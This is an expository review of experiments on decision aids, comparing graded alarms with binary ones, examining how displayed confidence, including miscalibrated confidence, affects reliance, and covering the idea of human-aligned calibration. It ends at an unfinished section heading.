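Whether the extra information changes a decision depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, a user who can't check should answer any alert with more than a 5% chance of being right. Warnings and alarms both exceed that cutoff, so the user should answer both, and the distinction makes no difference. If a miss is only four times as bad, the cutoff is 20%, and the user should answer alarms and ignore warnings. The weighted total of errors per 10,000 cases is then 1,216, compared with 1,823 for answering every alert.

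A binary aid with a single threshold at 2 would have served the second user just as well. Graded alerts are more useful when the same aid serves people who weigh misses and false alarms differently, or when users can act on alarms immediately and check warnings if they have time.

### Experiments with warnings and alarms

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms in 1988. They expected people to act directly on the strongest alerts and check only the weaker ones, leaving more time for other work. They tested the idea on four people, so the experiment is best seen as exploratory. Later researchers describe its results differently. Clark and Bustamante (2008), in *Enhancing decision making by implementing likelihood alarm technology in integrated displays*, report improvements in both the main and the secondary task. Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation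 in Multitask Environments*, report that likelihood alarms helped only when workload was high and did not improve how people divided their attention.

Bustamante and Bliss (2005), in *Effects of Workload and Likelihood Information on Human Response to Alarm Signals*, tested 30 students with both a binary and a graded alarm for engine faults. The students' main tasks were tracking a target and managing fuel, and to respond to an alert they had to leave those tasks and look at the engine readings. The binary alarm sounded 100 times in each half-hour session, and 18 of those alarms were true. The graded version divided the same 100 alerts into 84 warnings, of which 5% were true, and 16 alarms, of which 88% were true. The experimenters told the students these figures.

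| | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts answered | 54% | 37% |
| False alerts answered | 54% | 27% |
| True alerts answered | 56% | 80% |

With the binary alarm, students answered true and false alerts at almost the same rate, as expected when the alerts look and sound identical. With the graded alarm, they answered fewer alerts but more of the true ones, especially when workload was high. The grading was useful because of how the task was scored. If students read the engine data correctly, answering a true alert gained them 6 points compared with ignoring it, and answering a false one lost them 1, so an alert was worth answering if its chance of being true was above about 14%. The binary alerts had an 18% chance of being true, only just above this cutoff, while one graded level was far below it and the other far above.

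The stronger alerts also used a red circle, the word "DANGER" and a high-pitched tone, while the weaker ones used a yellow circle, the word "WARNING" and a lower tone. Some of the difference in response may therefore reflect how urgent the alerts seemed. Bustamante and Bliss cite earlier work suggesting that PPV matters far more than perceived urgency.

A 2014 experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey examined what happens when people can check whether an alert is right. Sixty participants ordered chemicals for a simulated plant while an alarm system tested containers of the finished product. Half used a binary system and half a graded one. In each half, some participants could open a picture showing whether a container was faulty, while the rest had only the system's result. Both systems alerted for 68 of every 100 containers. The graded system used a second threshold to divide these alerts into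 52 warnings ("possibly too high") and 16 alarms ("too high").

| Type of alert | Share that were true | Repaired, no check available | Repaired without checking, check available | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | 43% | About 70% | 1% | 92% |
| Graded: warning | 29% | 31% | 1% | 92% |
| Graded: alarm | 88% | 99% | 63% | 37% |

When people couldn't check the alerts, they acted on almost every alarm and ignored most warnings. When they could, they checked nearly all the warnings but accepted most of the alarms without checking.

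When participants could not check the alerts, those using the graded system made fewer wrong decisions. When they could check, users of both systems made equally few errors, probably because the picture was easy to read and removed all doubt. Few real workplaces offer such an easy check. Users of the graded system also did better on the ordering task, whether or not they could check, because they spent less time dealing with alerts.

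Participants trusted the graded system more than the binary one, even though its first threshold was the same. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people don't count a false warning as an error, because "possibly too high" leaves open that the container is fine. But among participants who could check, trust in the graded system fell during the experiment while trust in the binary one rose slightly. Users of the graded system mostly checked warnings, so they saw its weakest alerts most often.

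### Whether the gain comes from grading or from a higher threshold

Ignoring the binary alarms, which Wiczorek and Manzey interpret as a cry wolf effect, would have given the best score to a participant who couldn't check the containers. Participants lost two points for every wrong decision in the alert task, whether they repaired a good container or left a faulty one, so answering an alert was worthwhile only if it was more than 50% likely to be right. Only 43% of the binary alarms were true. Ignoring all 68 would have left 29 faulty containers unrepaired, while answering them all would have meant repairing 39 good ones. By the same rule, users of the graded system should have answered the alarms and ignored the warnings, which would have led to 17 errors in total.

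A binary system with its threshold at the higher level would also have led to 17 errors. The experiment compared a graded system with a binary one whose threshold was too low for these costs, so it showed that adding a second threshold helped, but not that grading was better than raising the binary system's threshold.

In a follow-up experiment reported in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave 44 students the same two tasks without the option to check. They compared the binary and three-stage systems with a four-stage one, which divided the warnings into amber and yellow. All three systems had a d′ of 1.7, a base rate of 30% and the same first threshold. After a practice block, they told the students the true PPVs.

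| System | Alert | Share that were true | Alerts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Red | 43% | 38 of 68 |
| Three-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Three-stage | Yellow | 29% | 12 of 52 |
| Four-stage | Red | 88% | 16 of 16 |
| Four-stage | Amber | 50% | 12 of 18 |
| Four-stage | Yellow | 18% | 1 of 34 |

Users of the three-stage system made fewer wrong decisions than users of the binary one, and users of the four-stage system made fewer still. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of faulty containers left unrepaired did not fall significantly.

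Grading improved performance on the ordering task in the earlier experiment but not in this one. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that users of the binary system answered fewer alarms this time (about 55%, compared with 70%), which left less effort for grading to save.

The students who used the four-stage system treated yellow warnings almost exactly like a green light. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that these students may have reduced the four stages to two by using only the middle threshold. If so, a binary system set at that threshold would have worked just as well. They propose testing this, and cite an earlier experiment in which a higher threshold made people comply more with a binary alarm without increasing the total number of misses.

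Ignoring warnings can be a safety problem, because some of them are true. Users of the three-stage system ignored 40 of their 52 warnings. At a PPV of 29%, about 12 of those 40 would have been for containers that really were faulty. The higher the upper threshold, the more real events fall among the warnings. In this experiment, warnings covered 15 of the 29 faulty containers that the system detected, compared with 4 of the 18 engine faults in Bustamante and Bliss's experiment. For the example aid, warnings would cover 171 of the 421 detected events.

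The high PPV of the red alarms also depends on how common the events are. In the follow-up experiment, the system gave a red alarm for about 14 of the 30 faulty containers and 2 of the 70 good ones. If only 1% of containers were faulty, red alarms from the same detector with the same thresholds would be right about 14% of the time. Bustamante and Bliss achieved a PPV of 88% when engine faults were present in only one second out of every 100, but they simulated a detector with a d′ of nearly 4.

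### Where grading made no difference or did harm

Grading is less likely to help when the first threshold is so low that it adds many weak warnings, or when the original alarm was already good enough to follow. Wiczorek and Manzey describe a 2009 experiment by Clark, Peyton and Bustamante in which a graded system with a low first threshold did no better than a binary alarm that tended to miss events. This fits the idea that raising a binary alarm's threshold can bring much of the benefit of grading.

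In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, grading the alerts did not improve the pilots' performance on their other task. Wiczorek and Manzey say the results suggest that a lower threshold may slow responses to graded alerts more than to binary ones. But they doubt that the system counts as a likelihood alarm, because its levels stood for different distances between aircraft.

Clark and Bustamante's experiment shows that the benefit of a graded alarm can disappear when most alarms are true. Forty students used a binary or graded engine alarm, and either 10% or 90% of the alarms were true. The experimenters set this rate by changing how often the engines malfunctioned. At 10%, students with the graded alarm distinguished true from false alarms much better, with an accuracy score of 0.77 compared with 0.51 for those with the binary alarm. At 90%, both groups scored 0.50 because they answered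 practically every alarm, which is reasonable when nine in ten are true.

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested whether the best type of alert depends on the aid's accuracy. Graduate students searched X-ray images of subway passengers' bags for guns, knives and other forbidden items, which appeared in 30% of the images. The aid's overall accuracy was 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on the group. Each student saw 100 images with a binary aid ("Danger" or "Safe") and 100 with a graded aid that added "Warning" and "Possible safe". For another 100 images, the aid hid everything it judged safe. Only six students in each group provided usable data.

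The students' d′ rose steadily with the binary aid's accuracy, but with the graded aid it rose between 70% and 80% accuracy and then fell to 1.87 at 90%. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56 at 90%, so the students would have done better by following it without looking at the images. The students did significantly better with the binary aid than with the graded one only at 90% accuracy.

Zhou recommends graded alerts for less accurate aids and binary alerts for highly accurate ones. The first recommendation rests on interviews and on trust ratings that mostly did not differ significantly, and the detection results do not support it. The second has some support, but Zhou's explanation that the extra messages confused students is hard to reconcile with the fact that only 16 of 100 images in the 90% group carried a "Warning" or "Possible safe". With six students, one or two poor sessions could account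 for much of the drop. The abstract on the publisher's website also gives different statistics from the paper, including a significant overall effect of alarm type that was not significant in the paper.

The students in the 90% group gave their highest trust ratings to the aid that hid "Safe" images, although it would have hidden about 3 of every 30 forbidden items. In the 70% group, where it would have hidden 9 of 30, students said in interviews that hiding images was unacceptable.

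Zhou states that "Danger" conveyed the same information in the binary and graded aids, but the expected counts in the paper show that it did not:

| Aid's overall accuracy | "Danger" is right, binary aid | "Danger" is right, graded aid | "Warning" is right, graded aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 69% | 41% |
| 80% | 63% | 77% | 44% |
| 90% | 79% | 89% | 43% |

The graded aid marked weaker cases "Warning", so the cases it still marked "Danger" were more likely to be real. In the 70% group, a student who started with the binary aid would have learned that "Danger" was right half the time. With the graded aid, the student would then have underestimated how often "Danger" was right, which was more than two-thirds of the time.

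## Confidence shown case by case, accurate and false

With an overall figure such as "70% right", a user knows how far to trust an aid in general, but not which of its outputs to doubt. Alert levels with different PPVs help somewhat. A separate confidence figure for each case helps more, because the user can follow the aid where it is likely to be right and look more carefully where it isn't.

Suppose an aid is right in 70% of cases and its user, working alone, in 65%. A user who knows only these two figures does best by following the aid every time. Now suppose the aid is right 90% of the time in half of the cases and 50% of the time in the other half, and the display shows the correct figure beside each case. The user can then follow the aid when the display shows 90% and use their own judgment when it shows 50%. If the user is equally accurate in both halves, they will be right in 77.5%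 of all cases.

The same policy lowers accuracy when the figures are false. If the display showed 90% beside the weak half and 50% beside the strong half, a user who believed it would be right only 57.5% of the time, which is worse than either the aid or the user alone.

Most experiments on case-level confidence use aids that always recommend an answer, so the confidence they display is the probability that the answer is right. These experiments therefore don't test how people respond to an alert that is justified even though the probability displayed with it is low.

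### Pilots with an icing aid

Wrong advice can leave people worse off than no advice. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, an early test of an aid for in-flight icing, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display describing the problem, and nine had a command display giving instructions for handling it. Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the icing. When the information was inaccurate, pilots with a display did worse than those without one, especially if they had the command display.

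McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether seeing an aid's own confidence could help pilots tell good advice from bad. They divided 30 instructor pilots into two groups of 15. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network aid to help detect and handle icing. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other saw its continually updated confidence.

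*Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems* (Price, 2012) reports that overall reliability in the experiment was 70% and that the updated display showed the aid's confidence for the current trial and the previous four.

The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer icing-related stalls, were more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when it didn't work, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow the aid when they shouldn't have, especially under high workload.

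The reversals show how the display may have helped. A pilot who follows the aid and sees no improvement must decide whether the response needs more time or the advice was wrong. If the aid is right 70% of the time, the pilot has some reason to persist. If its confidence in this case is low, the advice is more likely to be wrong, and the pilot can change the response sooner.

The updated group saw both the current confidence and a short history, so the experiment can't show which one produced the benefit. The history alone might have improved their estimates of the aid's accuracy. Price also finds it unclear how closely the displayed confidence followed the aid's actual accuracy. The results support giving pilots updated confidence, but they don't show how well calibrated it has to be.

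They also don't settle whether the display takes attention away from other work. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the confidence display added no extra burden, but Price objects that the test can't show a difference between the groups if everyone fails it.

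### A task in which confidence made no difference

Price describes a second favourable result, from an experiment by Spain and Bliss (2009) in which people searched images for targets. They followed the aid more often when it displayed 75% confidence than when it displayed 50% or 25%. When the images were degraded, they tended to follow the aid at high confidence and use their own judgement at low confidence.

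Her own experiment had less encouraging results. She asked 100 adults aged 18 to 27 to choose prescription drug plans from tables of 15, with 45 seconds per question. An aid recommended one plan. Four groups also saw the aid's confidence (25%, 50% or 75%) as a number, pie chart, verbal rating or facial expression, and a fifth group wasn't shown it. Participants could accept the recommendation, reject it, or look at four alternatives before deciding. After each question, they learned whether their choice was correct.

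The type of display had no effect on how much participants trusted the aid, whether Price measured trust by ratings or by behaviour. The groups that saw the aid's confidence also performed no better than the group that didn't. Price doubts that participants used the confidence figures at all. She had warned that people with little attention to spare may gain nothing from more information, and this task was demanding.

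The design may also have taught some participants to ignore the confidence figures. Each person answered 30 questions with an aid that was right as often as it claimed and 30 with an aid that was right about two-thirds of the time, whatever confidence it showed. Ignoring the latter's figures was sensible, and the half of participants who used that aid first may have kept ignoring the figures when they switched to the other.

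A null result from this task supports Price's advice to test a confidence display against a group without one before spending money on it. It doesn't disprove the benefit to pilots, who faced a different problem and had far more expertise. McGuirl and Sarter's comparison group knew the aid's overall reliability, so their experiment measured the effect of adding updated confidence to that figure.

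### Matching and mismatched confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested what happens when the confidence attached to an answer is misleading. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated aid's answer, with the aid labelled highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their own answer.

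The aid followed a script and was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles (50%), whereas participants in a pilot study had solved only about 26%. Its confidence label matched its accuracy in eight cases, where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. The label did not match in seven cases, where it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. The other five answers were labeled medium confidence.

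After seeing the advice, participants improved their accuracy by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with matching confidence (95% confidence interval 18 to 23), but by only 2 points on the mismatched ones (0 to 4).

Fregosi and colleagues also measured over-reliance and under-reliance, which they call automation bias and conservatism bias. The over-reliance measure covers puzzles where the participant started with the right answer and the aid was wrong. It compares the odds of ending with a wrong answer with the odds of keeping the right one, so a value below 1 means participants mostly kept the right answer. The under-reliance measure covers puzzles where the participant started with a wrong answer and the aid was right. It compares the odds of staying wrong with the odds of correcting the answer.

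| Aid's advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Matching confidence | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Mismatched confidence | 0.46 | 6.29 |
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |

Over-reliance was about three times as high with mismatched confidence, and under-reliance was nearly 12 times as high. The increase in under-reliance probably did more harm here. Most participants began with a wrong answer, so they lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice.

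The first two rows of the table mostly repeat the others. Over-reliance can only occur when the aid is wrong, and a wrong answer with matching confidence is one with low confidence. The over-reliance figures for "matching" and "low" are therefore identical, as are those for "mismatched" and "high". The under-reliance figures also pair up, with small discrepancies. The table shows that people tended to accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice, whether or not it was right.

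### What the experiment meant by "calibrated"

Fregosi and colleagues called the matching cases calibrated and the mismatched ones miscalibrated. But calibration is a property of many cases taken together. If "high confidence" means 80%, a calibrated aid should be wrong in one of every five answers with that label. Under the experiment's definition, each of those errors would count as miscalibration.

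The experiment tested discrimination at least as much as calibration. The label separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly in the matching cases and was always the wrong way round in the mismatched cases. Real aids rarely reach either extreme. An overconfident aid can still show higher confidence in the answers that are more likely to be right. The difference between 20 points and 2 therefore probably exaggerates what a designer would gain by recalibrating an ordinary aid.

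Each participant also worked with only one aid, and Fregosi and colleagues sorted its answers into two sets. Overall, its labels carried almost no information. A participant who believed every high-confidence answer and disbelieved every low-confidence one would have judged the advice correctly in 8 of 15 cases, barely better than chance. People still followed the labels, though nobody had told them whether the labels were accurate. The first three answers contained no errors or mismatches, which may have given participants too good a first impression.

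All participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the matching and mismatched sets may have differed in difficulty, which would affect the size of the effect. The low starting accuracy also limited the harm that confident wrong advice could do, because people who are right only a quarter of the time have few right answers that an aid could turn into wrong ones. False confidence could do much more damage among experts who are usually right.

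Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed the mismatches, because they rated matching advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants could solve some of the puzzles themselves, and on those they would have recognised a confident wrong answer without knowing how accurate the aid's labels were in general. Their ratings varied more with the level of confidence, averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice.

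Fregosi and colleagues used verbal confidence labels because people often misread percentages and researchers disagree about what the percentages mean. They cite one study that treated 75% as high confidence and another that treated it as medium. Labels hide this disagreement without resolving it, since one user may read "highly confident" as 75% and another as 95%. A developer must also decide which frequency a label stands for before checking whether it is calibrated.

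### Showing confidence or leaving it out

If false confidence misleads people, a designer could show no confidence at all. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), compared showing confidence with hiding it, for both good and bad aids. They asked 135 people to identify 192 distorted images, each showing one of 16 things, such as a bear, a boat or a clock. For each image, participants answered alone, saw an image classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one.

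One classifier was less accurate than people, one about as accurate, and one more accurate. About half of the participants saw only the classifier's first choice highlighted. The others saw all the plausible answers shaded in green, with darker green for greater confidence.

| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer when the display showed confidence | Odds of changing the first answer |
|---|---|---|
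| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate | No significant difference | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These are changes in odds, so the changes in accuracy were smaller. For someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time, a 23% fall in the odds lowers that to about 64%, and a 14% rise increases it to about 73%.

With the best classifier, people changed their answers less often and were right more often. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues think the display let confident participants keep their own answer when the classifier was unsure. Without it, they could judge the classifier only by its general record.

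With the worst classifier, showing confidence made people change their answers more often and do worse. This classifier also had the largest calibration error, so the shades of green used to show confidence may have misled them. Feedback on up to 192 images didn't remove the harm, possibly because participants who saw only the first choice learned that the classifier was poor and discounted everything it suggested, while those who saw confidence still found dark green answers credible.

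Tejeda Lemus and colleagues tentatively conclude that designers should hide confidence when its calibration error is high. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of poor calibration from that of poor accuracy, because the worst classifier had both. The display with confidence also added the classifier's second and third choices, which could help someone undecided between two answers or tempt someone with the right answer to change it.

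### Telling users that the confidence is wrong

A less drastic remedy is to keep the confidence display and warn users that it is too high or too low. Two online experiments with 126 people each tested whether people notice such errors on their own, and whether a warning improves their decisions. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered alone, saw the aid's answer and its confidence as a percentage and on a colour scale, and then gave a final answer. Without help, people were right about 65% of the time.

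The aid was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average confidence was 60% for the underconfident group, 70% for the well-calibrated group and 80% for the overconfident group, and individual figures varied by up to 15 points around the average. Participants practised on 10 photographs, answered questions about their trust in the aid, and then judged 30 more photographs without feedback.

"Well calibrated" here meant only that average confidence equalled average accuracy, which can hide large errors at particular figures.

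In the first experiment, participants received no feedback during practice. They had trouble detecting the miscalibration and tended to assume the aid's stated confidence was accurate. The aid's overconfidence led them to accept more of its wrong answers, and its underconfidence led them to reject more of its right ones. Both reduced how much they gained from the aid.

One would expect this from people who take the figures literally, because a false display changes their effective cutoff without their knowing it. Someone who follows the aid whenever it shows at least 65% will follow some answers that are only 55% likely to be right if it overstates by 10 points, and will reject answers that are up to 75% likely to be right if it understates by the same amount.

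The second experiment added a warning. Before practice, participants read that their aid was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, with an explanation of the term. After each practice photograph, they also learned whether their final answer was right, and at the end of practice they learned how accurate they and the aid had been. Most participants now recognised how the aid's confidence was wrong.

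Their decisions didn't improve. The table shows the results after the warning. "Switched to wrong advice" is the misuse rate and "did not switch to right advice" is the disuse rate.

| Aid | Average confidence | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| Well calibrated | 70% | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
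| Overconfident | 80% | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The high disuse rates seem to include photographs on which the participant had already given the aid's answer and had no need to switch, so the differences between groups are more informative. The aid was right on 21 of the 30 photographs, so with a difference of about 8 percentage points, participants warned about the overconfident aid adopted its right answers on between one and two fewer photographs. That is enough to account for nearly all of their smaller gain in accuracy.

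The warning made people more cautious about all of the aid's advice. Compared with the overconfident group in the first experiment, the warned group accepted significantly fewer of the aid's wrong answers, but it also rejected more of the right ones, with a disuse rate of 80% instead of 73%. Its gain in accuracy was not significantly different.

The response to underconfidence is more surprising. None of the measures of behaviour changed significantly from the first experiment, although people who learn that an aid is right more often than its stated confidence implies should follow it more. Participants trusted the aid's predictions less than the well-calibrated group did, even though the predictions were equally accurate and the participants had just seen results from practice. They apparently took the inaccurate confidence figures as a sign that the aid was poor in general.

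### Why a warning may not help

A warning that an aid is overconfident on average doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Suppose an aid shows 90% in every case but is right 90% of the time in half of them and 50% in the other half. A user who learns that its overall accuracy is 70% can correct every 90% to 70%. The new figure is right on average, but the user still doesn't know which half to doubt. Someone who is right 65% of the time alone should still follow the aid in every case. If they lose trust and ignore it, they will do worse than a user who never saw the warning and kept following the aid.

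The warnings in the experiment may also have led participants to correct too much. The message about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that shows 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, and the message about underconfidence reversed the two figures. Both examples have a gap of 20 points, but the actual gap was 10. A more precise message might have worked better, although feedback during practice should have given participants some idea of the aid's real accuracy.

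The comparison has other limits. The people with and without warnings took part in separate experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The second experiment also combined the warning with feedback, so its results can't show how much each contributed. Because neither experiment included a group that saw no confidence figures, they can't show whether miscalibrated figures with a warning are better than none.

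Even so, the results are a good reason not to substitute a warning for calibration. A developer who knows that an aid overstates its confidence by 10 points can subtract them before displaying the figure, so that users don't have to. This won't make weak answers easier to distinguish from strong ones, but it avoids telling people that the aid is faulty when its answers are as accurate as before.

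## Combining the aid's confidence with the user's own judgement

Even when a display's figures are accurate, the user has to decide how to act on them. A user who relies only on the aid's calibrated probability can use a single cutoff, a/(a + b), where a is the harm from a false alarm and b is the harm from a miss. But most users also have evidence of their own, such as the X-ray image a screener sees or the patient a nurse sees, and the right cutoff for the aid's figure depends on that evidence.

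### How the cutoff moves with the user's evidence

The simplest case is one where the aid and the user make independent errors. If we already know whether an event is present, the aid's score then tells us nothing more about what the user will notice. The true odds of an event are:

true odds = displayed odds × L

L is the likelihood ratio of the user's own evidence, or how many times more likely that evidence is when there is an event than when there isn't. Suppose a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so a nurse should act when the probability of deterioration is at least 5%. If the nurse's observations triple the odds of deterioration (L = 3), the nurse should act when the aid displays 1.7% or more. If the patient looks well and this cuts the odds to a third (L = 1/3), the nurse should act only when it displays 13.6% or more. The display cutoff is about eight times as high in the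 second case, although the cutoff for the combined probability is 5% in both.

A similar rule exists for aids that only alert or stay silent. Robinson and Sorkin (1985) modelled a user who applies one cutoff to their own evidence after an alert and another after a silence. Bartlett and McCarley's *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (2017) gives the best cutoff when both kinds of error are equally serious. Under this rule, the user decides that an event is present if L is at least (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability of an event given the aid's output. For the baggage aid described earlier, the cutoff is 0.67 after an alert and about 27 after a silence, so without a red frame the screener needs strong evidence to decide that there is a bomb. Bartlett and McCarley report that people shift their cutoffs in the right direction, but by less than the rule requires.

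### When a calibrated display misleads a consistent user

When the aid's and the user's errors are independent, higher confidence from either one always means the event is more likely. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) showed that this can stop being true when the aid and the user share some of the same evidence, even if the aid is perfectly calibrated.

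They call a policy monotone if a user who acts at one pair of confidence levels (their own and the aid's) would also act if either level were higher. They argue that any rational user would follow such a policy. They prove that in infinitely many decision problems, every monotone policy does worse than the best possible one, even though the aid is perfectly calibrated and events become more common as the user's confidence rises.

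A hypothetical hospital ward shows how this can happen. For each of 1,000 patients, the aid displays either 10% or 20%, and the nurse is either worried or not. The table gives the number of patients who deteriorate.

| | Aid displays 10% | Aid displays 20% | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse not worried | 30 of 600 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 50 of 700 (7%) |
| Nurse worried | 40 of 100 (40%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 300 (27%) |
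| All | 70 of 700 (10%) | 60 of 300 (20%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |

The bottom row shows that the aid is perfectly calibrated, and the last column shows that the nurse's worry is informative. But when the nurse is worried, patients for whom the aid displays 10% are twice as likely to deteriorate as those for whom it displays 20%. This could happen if both the aid and the nurse react to a fast pulse, which is often harmless. When the nurse is worried despite a low figure, the reason is more likely to be something serious that the aid doesn't measure, such as sudden confusion.

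Suppose a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and a miss as a loss of 3, so the nurse should act when the true probability is at least 25%. The best policy is to act only when the nurse is worried and the aid displays 10%, which gives a total loss of 330. This policy isn't monotone, because a worried nurse would have to act at 10% and hold back at 20%. The best monotone policy is to act whenever the nurse is worried, with a total loss of 370. That policy doesn't require the aid, so a nurse who follows it gains nothing from the calibrated display.

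A more accurate model of the same measurements wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that it can arise even if the aid displays the exact probability of an event given everything it measures, because the user has information that the aid lacks. Their theorem doesn't show how common such cases are.

### Human alignment

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose a further condition, human alignment, which limits how far the true probability can fall when neither the user nor the aid becomes less confident. With H for the user's confidence that an event is present, f for the aid's displayed probability and Y for the outcome, the condition is:

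P(Y = 1 | H = h, f = s) − P(Y = 1 | H = h′, f = s′) ≤ α

for all h ≤ h′ and s ≤ s′. The definition allows the designer to set aside up to a share α/2 of the cases at each level of user confidence. Alignment is perfect when α is zero. The ward satisfies the condition with α = 0.20, the difference between 40% and 20% for the worried nurse.

They also proved that some monotone policy comes close to the best possible one when α is small. In terms of the two costs, its average loss per case exceeds the minimum by at most

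α × (b + 1.5a).

For the ward, the bound is 0.20 × 4.5 = 0.9 per patient, or 900 for 1,000 patients, far more than the actual excess of 40. The bound is too loose to predict the loss here, but it shows that perfect alignment removes the conflict between consistent behaviour and the best decisions.

A designer can achieve alignment by calibrating the aid separately within each level of user confidence, a form of the multicalibration described earlier. If every displayed figure is within α/2 of the true probability at every level, then the true probability is at most s + α/2 at (h, s) and at least s′ − α/2 at (h′, s′). Because s ≤ s′, the first probability can exceed the second by at most α.

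On the ward, the nurse would first record whether they were worried. Where the aid previously showed 10%, it would then show 40% if the nurse was worried and 5% if not. The 20% figures would stay the same. Every figure would be accurate both overall and at each level of worry. Because the display would already account for the nurse's worry, the nurse could go back to a single cutoff of 25%, and the loss would fall to 330.

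This correction requires users to commit to a judgement before they see the aid's figure, which takes time and may be impractical in an emergency. It also requires cases with known outcomes at every level of user confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez describe one method that divides the cases at each level into equally large groups by the aid's score, then displays the observed frequency in each group. Halving the permitted α requires roughly four times as many cases, and adding user levels or groups also increases the number needed. A designer may need new data if the aid's users change, since another group of nurses may worry about different patients.

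Existing data gave some support for the theory. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analysed 15,063 judgements by 471 people in the United States, who dated paintings, detected sarcasm, recognised cities or guessed whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Whatever their initial confidence, participants adjusted it upwards more when the aid's figure was higher, as a monotone policy requires. With advice, they discriminated better than they had alone in all four tasks, but better than the aid alone only in the city task, where alignment was best. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this comparison can't show that alignment caused the difference.

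### A card game that varied alignment

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) varied alignment within one task, an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards and guessed the colour of a card picked at random. They stated their confidence that it was red, saw the aid's percentage, and could then change their guess. Each point they won was worth £0.12.

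The aid was calibrated by design. It displayed each percentage for two piles, one with more red cards than that percentage would give and one with fewer by the same amount. For example, the two piles for which it displayed 46% were 46% red when combined.

The experimenters varied alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. One group saw an unbiased sample. A second group saw a sample that exaggerated the difference between the pile and the aid's figure, so a pile redder than the figure looked redder still. A third group saw a sample biased the other way, which made the pile look closer to the aid's figure than it was. At any given figure, the third group tended to be less confident in red when the pile was redder, which is the reverse of what alignment requires.

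A fourth group saw cards biased in the same way as the third group's, but with aid figures recalibrated for each of four levels of participant confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used data from 302 of the 703 participants for this correction and assigned the rest to the four groups, with about 100 in each. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez measured both properties in every group:

| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Average alignment error | Expected calibration error |
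|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 0.06 | 0.0003 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the aid's figure | 0.10 | 0.0007 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the aid's figure | 0.20 | 0.0069 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, aid recalibrated | 0.12 | 0.0024 | 0.033 |

Of the three groups with the original aid, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest calibration error. The aid was designed to be equally calibrated in all three, so the differences in calibration error probably came from which cards the game happened to pick. But a designer who chose between these displays by measured calibration error would have picked the one that was hardest to combine with the participants' own judgement.

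The experimenters counted a guess as correct if it matched the majority colour of the pile, whatever card the game had picked. The two better-aligned groups corrected a wrong first guess at least 15 percentage points more often than the worst-aligned group, but ended with the right answer 1 or 2 points less often when their first guess was right. The aid therefore helped them more overall, although it also misled them slightly more.

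The 15-point difference probably overstates the benefit of better alignment alone, because misleading cards in the worst-aligned group looked similar to the aid's figure, so the aid contradicted wrong guesses less often. The best possible results with a monotone policy hardly differed between the groups, so the limit in the theorem can't explain most of the difference.

The recalibrated group is a fairer test because its participants saw the same kind of cards as the worst-aligned group, and only the aid's figures differed. Recalibration reduced the average alignment error to about a third, but participants gave the right final answer only about 2 points more often, whether their first guess was right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was strong when the first guess was right but weak when it was wrong. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect larger gains from a finer correction based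 on more data.

Participants also had a reason to defer to the aid. They were told that it had access to every card in the pile, though unknown errors might affect its figures. Its information was worth only about 13 cards, while participants saw 21.

### Learning a cutoff for each level of confidence

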